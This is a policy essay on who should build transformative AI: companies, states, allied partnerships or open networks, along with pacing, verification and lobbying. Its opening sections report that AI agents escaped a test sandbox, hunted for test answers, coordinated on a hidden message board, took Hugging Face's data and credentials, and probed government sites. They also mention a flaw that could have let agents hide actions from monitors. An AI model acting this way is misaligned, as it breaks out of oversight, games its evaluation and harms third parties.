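In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. The agents escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and searched for answers to the test. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and divided up the work. They obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and credentials for its internal messaging platform, but none of it improved their scores.

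The test was part of the problem. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. A few declined to join the attack, describing it as unethical in their written reasoning.

OpenAI had switched off the protections it uses in public products to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make this kind of attack more than 100 times less likely. It also estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with hindsight, but the results are consistent with Stix and colleagues' warning about internal safeguards.

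There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and testing resumed after repairs. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

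OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July, in a statement that also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. He said no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. His remark also counts against a secret state project, but the incident is some evidence against the view that competition makes companies open, because the public first heard about it from the victim.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks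 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's own report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Defenders of private development can fairly reply that a state laboratory might have made the same mistakes. If it had run the same test on the same model without protections, its agents could also have escaped, and officials might have classified the incident. Better rules would help in either case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them. A government could require both of every developer without owning any of them.

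### Whether a company can afford to slow down

OpenAI slowed down after this incident, even though companies that race one another have a reason to keep going. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

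Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its models over cyber risks. OpenAI's own safety policy required the delay, and the company told the White House about it voluntarily.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join the delay. That August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI was accepting a delay when investors would be comparing the two.

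OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

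Outsiders could not fully confirm that the problems were fixed. In October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

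These pauses show that a company can slow down without a government order. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for long enough, or before anything had gone wrong. Both of OpenAI's broader training pauses followed an escape and lasted two weeks or less, although it held back its largest run for longer, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume. A company would find it much harder to pause for three months to investigate a fault, especially if a rival were only two months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the industry to slow down together, and six technology companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord on safety controls, but neither the call nor the accord requires a rival to wait.

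## The case that neither should win: shared projects and refusing to race

A company that pauses on its own may fall behind a rival, and a government that takes over AI development may provoke other governments to do the same. Some people conclude that nobody should reach transformative AI alone. They want a group of democracies, a public laboratory or an open network of developers to build it instead. Others think the rush to build it is a bigger problem than who builds it, and want the leading countries and companies to slow down together or stop.

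### An allied partnership

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies train the most advanced models together. Belfield called this a US-led allied public-private partnership. The allies might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

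His reasoning starts with cost. If the trends of 2024 continued, he expected a single training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it about ten times as much. Universities and start-ups could not afford that, which would leave the largest technology companies, single governments, or several governments sharing the cost. The plan would make much less sense if developers could improve models without ever more computing power.

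Supporters of shared projects often ask for a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory where countries pool money for particle accelerators. Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN's research has little military use, so rival states can work there together. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies join in three tiers that differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and when they get access. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

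The partnership would begin by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips, because companies would already have ordered the current one. It would then build a data centre, probably in the United States, and train one model as a trial. Every year or two the partners would decide whether to pay for a larger model. People in member countries could use the model over the internet, or the partnership could send a copy to a licensed organisation in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends uranium to power stations.

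If the trial succeeded, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield stresses that this would not be a ban. In practice, though, a company that could not buy the chips would have as little chance of reaching the frontier as if the law forbade it. He accepts that going from perhaps four leading projects to one would concentrate power further.

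### Seven tests for a builder

Belfield ranks a corporate project, a national project and his allied partnership from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven tests.

| Test | What it requires | Corporate | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the project as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies cannot take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
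| Safe | The builder releases nothing until rigorous tests show it will not cause a catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | The project does not set off a race in which developers cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | The builder cannot easily turn the AI against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

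These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. They give only the order of the options, not how far apart they are. He thinks the trade-off is that a single government would guard a model best but would frighten other countries most, while companies would frighten them less but have the weakest security and the strongest pressure to rush.

The allied partnership ranks first on five tests and last on feasibility. High scores on the other tests cannot make up for that, because the project has to start before it can be safe or peaceful.

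It scores well on keeping peace and preventing misuse because it involves many people. A president planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to hide the plan from allied governments and companies, or persuade them to support it. Belfield therefore expects a rival to fear such an attack less. The partners would also have to show one another evidence about risks before a training run, and could share some of it with the rival as reassurance.

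A committee of governments might move too slowly. If every member had a veto, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do, any one of them could block a training run or an urgent halt. If members voted by majority, the United States could lose votes on a project it largely paid for. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

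That would fix the delay but remove much of the reason for inviting allies. A president who only had to consult them could ignore them, and if they left, the data centre and the model would still be in the United States. Allies would have more leverage at the start, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could join Britain, Canada and others in a rival project. Belfield doubts that Taiwan, Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection to do so.

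A technique he describes elsewhere in the paper could give allies lasting power. Engineers could design chips that start a large training run only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic key. This would give each partner a real veto, but it would also bring back the risk of deadlock. That risk may be worth accepting for decisions to start a run, because delaying a start is usually less dangerous than delaying a stop.

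More members would also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, though Belfield points out that several Americans spied on it too. Belfield would have American security agencies protect the computers in the United States. Staff would work under the kind of strict security that Aschenbrenner wanted, including giving up their phones at the door, which would make it harder to recruit them.

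The partnership would include only friendly countries. Belfield would leave China out because he thinks the danger of theft is too great, and his plan would keep China short of the chips it needs to compete. Chinese leaders could well find an alliance that controlled nearly all the best chips more threatening than a single American company. Belfield ranks the partnership first for being "non-adversarial", but that ranking depends on whether his offers of inspections and information would reassure China's leaders.

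### National laboratories for companies that fail

In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed a publicly owned AI developer within one country. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic might collapse even though their products are useful. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. The best models behave much alike, which holds down prices, and competitors only a few months behind give their models away.

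If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government split each of them in two. The researchers would work in something like the existing national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities with regulated prices, like water suppliers. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and pay would fall to civil service levels.

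This national project would differ in purpose from the one the USCC recommended to Congress. The laboratories would try to make AI as useful as possible and would give up the goal of replacing people with AGI. They would also train fewer models, since they would not have to outdo each other. Belfield thought nationalisation unlikely partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, but the government could buy them cheaply if they failed.

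Commenters objected that other firms would buy anything worth saving, and that the current administration would use the laboratories for control rather than the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent such misuse. R Street's fear that officials would interfere with a state-backed model's answers applies more strongly here, because the state would own the whole laboratory.

The plan also does little about the race. A company about to build transformative AI could probably find investors easily, so the government would take over only companies that were no longer likely to win. Researchers who disliked the new pay could move to a private developer still in the race.

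### Development without an owner

Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field in the 2000s, expects AGI by about 2029 and trusts neither companies nor governments to control it. He explained his plans in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 interview with Shapira. He is developing open-source AI that would run on computers around the world, with no central owner. He hopes to attract volunteers, as the Linux operating system did, and to use the processors in people's phones and laptops as well as data centres.

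His main fear concerns the months or years between the first AGI and superintelligence, when people could still direct the systems towards their own ends. If Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each had an AGI, they might push their systems to improve themselves as fast as possible to stay ahead. He would prefer many groups in many countries to have AGI. He thinks a benevolent world government would be a pleasant alternative but sees no sign that one is coming.

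Shapira, the host, said he could not see how a balance would emerge if everyone had access to superhuman power. Goertzel replied that a network of superintelligences could exchange thoughts directly and would find cooperation more efficient than conflict. His reply describes a later stage than the one he fears most, when a terrorist group could copy an open model and remove its safeguards, and without an owner nobody would have the authority to shut the network down.

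There are also practical doubts about whether such a network could build AGI first. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took about twice as long as training it in one place. Goertzel doesn't plan to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, so he needs better methods to beat them. He thinks he has some, but he hasn't yet shown that they lead to AGI.

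Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would speed up every group's research by the same amount if he could. Goertzel said yes, because he expects his own group to arrive first. So he is still racing, although he rejects a military arms race. He also has a financial interest in the result through a cryptocurrency his organisations use to pay developers.

### Why winning might not be worth it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's interest, even if that country is likely to win. They grant supporters of a race that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else, and that a rival might get it. They also assume, as in earlier models of AI races, that racing means giving up some safety for speed.

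They list five catastrophes that could follow. AGI might pursue its own goals and take power. A small group might use an obedient AGI to dominate the world. A country losing the race might start a war to stop the winner. A series of disruptions might wear societies down until they collapsed. Or people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lost control, even though each system did what its user wanted.

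Supporters of racing tend to rely on technical research to make AGI obedient, but success would remove only the danger of AGI pursuing its own goals. A perfectly obedient system could still help a dictator or frighten a rival into war. Dealing with those dangers takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are slow and become harder when developers keep their work secret.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value in a race, because a team that finds a serious fault cannot easily stop. The argument about study time assumes that as many people would work on safety at the slower pace, which might not be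 true if the slowdown caused investors to leave.

They then question whether winning would bring lasting dominance. A country might dominate rivals whose AI was far behind but not those only slightly behind, and a large lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leading model's weights, train their own models on its outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might create a larger lead, but would also make it harder for the leading country to keep control of its own systems.

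These arguments affect the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give to one country's possible results against a single rival.

| Result | Score on the racers' view | Score after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. With the revised scores, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare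 if they expect the other to leave.

The choice then depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Taken literally, the revised scores make restraint the better choice if that chance is more than one in three. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and small changes in outlook can move this threshold a lot. A country that scored domination by its rival at −10 instead of 0 would need to be about 85% sure of the rival's restraint before choosing restraint itself. A government that distrusts China can therefore accept nearly all of their argument and still decide to race.

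*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) derives the same trust dilemma from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. The paper argues that a race would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy, which many supporters of the race want to protect.

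Their argument is hard to rebut by denying that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Anyone who denies this, as Fearon does, has less reason to fear a war over AGI but also less reason to race for it. The danger of war is greatest around Taiwan, which is already a source of tension and makes the chips that both sides want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

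The online book Keep the Future Human argues that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, so the winner of the race would not hold the power it had raced to get. It attributes the corporate race to the money companies could make from AI that replaces workers completely, in a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Governments speak of science and growth, but military leaders also want to get AGI before anyone else. Both groups assume that more intelligence will give them more power.

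This argument is persuasive about machines far beyond human ability, though nobody can yet prove it. It is weaker for the systems that come before them. OpenAI could already decide who got Astra's full hacking abilities, which gave the company real power even though its agents sometimes escaped. A state might reasonably expect to gain a lot from AI at that level and plan to stop there. Its rivals would then have to guess whether it had stopped.

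### What the rival would do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no government is certain that its rival will race regardless, though they do not claim that a government with that certainty should hold back. Writing in 2025, they saw little government investment in frontier models, researchers who still moved between countries, and many developers who published their models' weights. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor spending showed that China was racing towards AGI. If the race has not begun, an American crash programme could start it.

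*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support. Rival leaders would only have to believe that losing control of superintelligence would be as bad for them as for everyone else; they wouldn't have to be generous. But leaders who think their own engineers can control it would see no reason to sign.

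A country whose rival keeps racing can also make threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage the attempt. States would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether states should threaten to attack data centres that train forbidden models. Such threats could buy time for an agreement, but better algorithms would gradually let developers use smaller data centres, which are harder to find. If states also got better at blocking cyberattacks, only missiles would be left as a deterrent. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model in a data centre might then bomb it and start the war the policy was meant to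 prevent.

### Who could verify a halt

An agreement would be safer, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. Belfield thinks inspectors would have some advantages over those who monitor nuclear material. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of electricity and equipment, and for many steps in making the chips, only one to three companies can do the work, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for nuclear goods that also have civilian uses.

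He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would register advanced chips and allow random audits to check that owners had not moved them. Inspectors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to solve it in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run. Inspectors would not need to see what the chip was computing.

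These methods would catch a large secret training run more easily than a small one. They would not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms, and good enough algorithms might let a developer use a data centre too small to notice. Thorough inspections could also expose military or commercial secrets, so states might refuse them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that inspectors can only report cheating, so states would also have to agree on penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. They found few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to deter a country that hoped to dominate the world.

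Belfield expected his institutions to take years or decades to build. People who think AGI may arrive within a few years would need a faster way to gain time, even if it were less reliable.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He did not ask for a halt. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to study how models work and make them safer.

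He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

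The first of his three steps is for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Amodei said some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that he expected this to be much harder.

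The evaluators could partly verify a slowdown, because they would see more of the training work from inside than METR and Redwood could in a six-day visit. But they could only check whether a company was keeping its promises, so unless the companies also agreed on a limit, a developer could follow all its rules and still race ahead.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would slow AI only for customers, while the companies went on using better systems in-house, where Stix and colleagues warned that safeguards tend to be weaker. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

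Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people receive the plan, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would keep the current leaders, including his company, in front. This does not make the plan wrong, but "pacing" could still end with a company building transformative AI first, only later and more carefully.

### The president's answer

Trump rejected the slowdown, though he has accepted voluntary safety controls through the White House Accord. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and it does not address the possibility that the winner loses control of what it built.

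The American president's refusal doesn't remove the evaluators, because companies can admit them without permission. The refusal is a bigger obstacle to limits on speed. Companies that need legal protection to coordinate can hardly expect it from a government that wants them to go faster, and no treaty with China is possible while the president opposes one.

The proposal was no more welcome in China, where the state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies, so he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent it from stealing or copying American models. These restrictions may be necessary to persuade Americans to slow down, but they give China a reason to see the whole plan as a way to keep it behind. Each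 government can now point to the other's response as a reason not to slow down.

In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for an AI law and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. According to the blogger Zvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented the principles as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws.

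Zvi objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence. Its strategy is to compete at the frontier so that other companies copy its safety practices, but they may also copy its speed. He considers those practices far from adequate and argues that a company could set the same example from second place.

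## Whether outsiders can change the outcome: the arguments on each side

Altman and Musk answered Amodei when he asked the industry to slow down, but most people who share his worry cannot expect a reply. As outsiders, they would have to persuade officials, legislators or companies that have no obligation to listen to them. Optimists think a few well-informed people can still shape what a government does. Sceptics think outsiders cannot affect the things that decide the race. Others think outsiders cannot determine who wins but can change the conditions under which the winner builds transformative AI.

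### Why a few informed people might matter

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so governments may overlook a serious weakness or be unprepared for a breakthrough. If independent researchers don't advise officials, officials will learn about AI mostly from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

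Much of this learning happens in committees, consultations and comment periods. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes AI rules taking shape there rather than in one sweeping law. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology sought candidates for a national AI advisory committee, and the Federal Trade Commission sought feedback on its AI work. Optimists expect few people with relevant knowledge to answer such calls, so a careful reply should stand out. That is more plausible for a notice about documentation than for a famous bill, though large companies can pay people to respond to both.

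Early texts also tend to last because officials reuse existing definitions, as Trump's order on "super intelligence" did. The people who write early laws can go on to higher office. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House of Representatives in November.

The optimists' case can hold even if most attempts fail. Writing a comment that has a 1% chance of improving a rule for every frontier developer could be a very good use of a researcher's week. But the 1% is a guess, and if the true figure is one in a million, the researcher should probably do something else.

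### Kingdon's policy windows

Timing may matter more than effort. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon explained how issues reach the American government's agenda in terms of three mostly separate "streams". In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone has a problem the proposals could solve. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and the balance between parties.

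A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it soon closes. Kingdon called the people who bring the three together policy entrepreneurs, and argued that they should write the proposal before the crisis because there will be no time afterwards. Officials can hold a workshop when nobody in power intends to act, so a government opening is not necessarily a policy window.

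In the summer of 2026, for example, the Hugging Face break-in gave politicians a vivid problem when proposals were already available. One was a framework that Anthropic (2026) was promoting on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. The framework would let governments check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe.

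There was political will for only part of this. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September included internal controls, board oversight and external audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It included no fines and no power to block a model. The accord followed the break-in, which does not prove that the break-in caused it, but the sequence fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, in this case one that opened only partway.

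The example is less encouraging for outsiders because a frontier developer wrote the proposal that was waiting. Kingdon's theory is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, since one can always attribute a proposal's failure to a lack of political will. And he was explaining how a subject gets onto the agenda, not who builds transformative AI first.

### Money, chips and closed rooms

Sceptics start from the size of the industry, which they say a witness at a single hearing cannot change. Segal reports that American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the government budgeted about $3.3 billion for AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. The United States also attracts the most talented researchers.

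Chips are the weakest part of this argument, since governments control their export. Officials can also delay a company directly. In June, according to PYMNTS, they moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity. Government decisions can therefore affect who is ahead, but sceptics can accept this and still doubt that outsiders influence those decisions.

Security decisions are especially hard for outsiders to influence. They can hardly criticise the NSA's threshold for frontier models, for example, because it depends on classified tests. Industry leaders have more access to government. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council, as the campaign group Issue One notes in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

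### If one company refuses, another may accept

Sceptics also doubt that refusing military work achieves much. According to the replaceability argument, when one company turns down a contract, another takes it, so the military gets its system anyway. The refusal then matters only to the extent that the two companies differ.

Suppose a company refuses to adapt its model to choose targets, and a rival whose model is four months behind agrees. The refusal delays the Pentagon by about four months, plus the time it takes to switch. If the first company would have insisted that a person approve every strike and the rival does not, the refusal has made the system more dangerous.

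Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which came to a head in early 2026, gives this argument mixed support. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate other technology companies. But the armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time, so they had not yet fully replaced it. Officials would also have less reason to intimidate other companies if they thought refusals did the government no harm.

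The argument is strongest when many companies can do the job. If only three can, and all three refuse, the Pentagon must accept an inferior model or try to build its own. Outsiders who want refusals to affect the outcome would therefore have to persuade several companies, or change the terms on which any company may accept the work.

### Who pays to be heard in Washington

Companies have far more lobbyists working on AI in Washington than anyone else. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, 26% of the total, up from 11% in 2022. In the group's report, *Generative Influence* (2026), Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities, campaigners and other clients for 18%. The count includes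 lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and most of these lobbyists also work on other subjects, so it is a better measure of how many people raise AI in Washington than of how much effort they put into it.

Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to federal filings. Anthropic now spends about as much in four months as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group outside the industry, spent on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026 ($2.81 million, according to Legis1).

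These sums do not show who got what they wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a bill in a filing does not reveal whether a company supports it. The companies also do not all want the same thing. Anthropic, for example, asks for stricter rules on frontier developers, including itself. The spending does suggest that companies think government decisions matter to them, which is some evidence against the view that private money alone settles the race.

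### The midterm elections

Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen, wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count.

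So the side that wanted regulation spent more, but not because ordinary citizens outspent the industry. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First's super PAC $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's parent organisation, though it says the money is for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers support, looks more like a group of outsiders, but it had just under $400,000 in the bank when Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

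The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost in June and later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

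Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that its allies also spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Candidates who win may still support policies their donors oppose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

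Voters were moving away from the industry's position. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than they fear the super PACs. But a bill has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto, so opponents can block it at any of these stages. This helps companies that want no new law. It can also help outsiders when the industry wants a law passed, as in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to pass a measure to stop states from regulating AI.

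### Changing the conditions

People who take the middle view accept most of the sceptics' account of who will be first, but argue that it still matters whether the winner has tested its system, protected the weights and let outside inspectors in. The California and New York laws on internal AI use cover more than one large developer, so someone who helps to pass such a law does not need to predict which company will win.

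This seems the most reasonable of the three positions if a company wins. It helps less if a military programme does, because California cannot require the Pentagon to file quarterly reports. Conditions on the military would have to come from Congress, the president or the Pentagon itself. Federal politicians may also remove the conditions on companies. Tanglis and O'Grady note that Trump signed an order in December 2025 that attempts to bar states from regulating AI.

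Changing the conditions of the race can also change who wins it, so the two are harder to separate than the middle view implies. A safety test that delays every developer by three months leaves their order unchanged, but if it delays only American companies, a Chinese rival gains three months on them. Opponents of almost any safety rule can therefore say that it helps China, and supporters need an answer, such as export controls that preserve the American lead.

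### What different outsiders can do

Researchers can offer officials knowledge that doesn't come from a company with something to sell. This is most useful for technical rules, such as what a test must measure. Their main limit is access. Companies control the newest models, and a researcher who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

Campaign groups can turn a technical complaint into a political one, and can keep promoting a proposal for years until it has a chance of being adopted. They need money to do this. Taking money from a frontier developer gets them heard but makes them easier to dismiss as part of a commercial rivalry.

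Employees have the most direct leverage over a company. A company can replace one engineer who resigns, but it would struggle to replace a whole research team in the middle of a race. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future amid strong objections from OpenAI's staff, according to NDTV Profit. That decision changed an executive's political giving but did not change the company's models. Employees' leverage will also shrink if AI systems take over more of their work.

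Voters can replace the officials who make the rules, but only at scheduled elections, where AI is one of many issues. They may have more effect locally. In 2026, forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which supply the computing power for AI. A company can usually build in another city, so these restrictions slow the race only if they become common.

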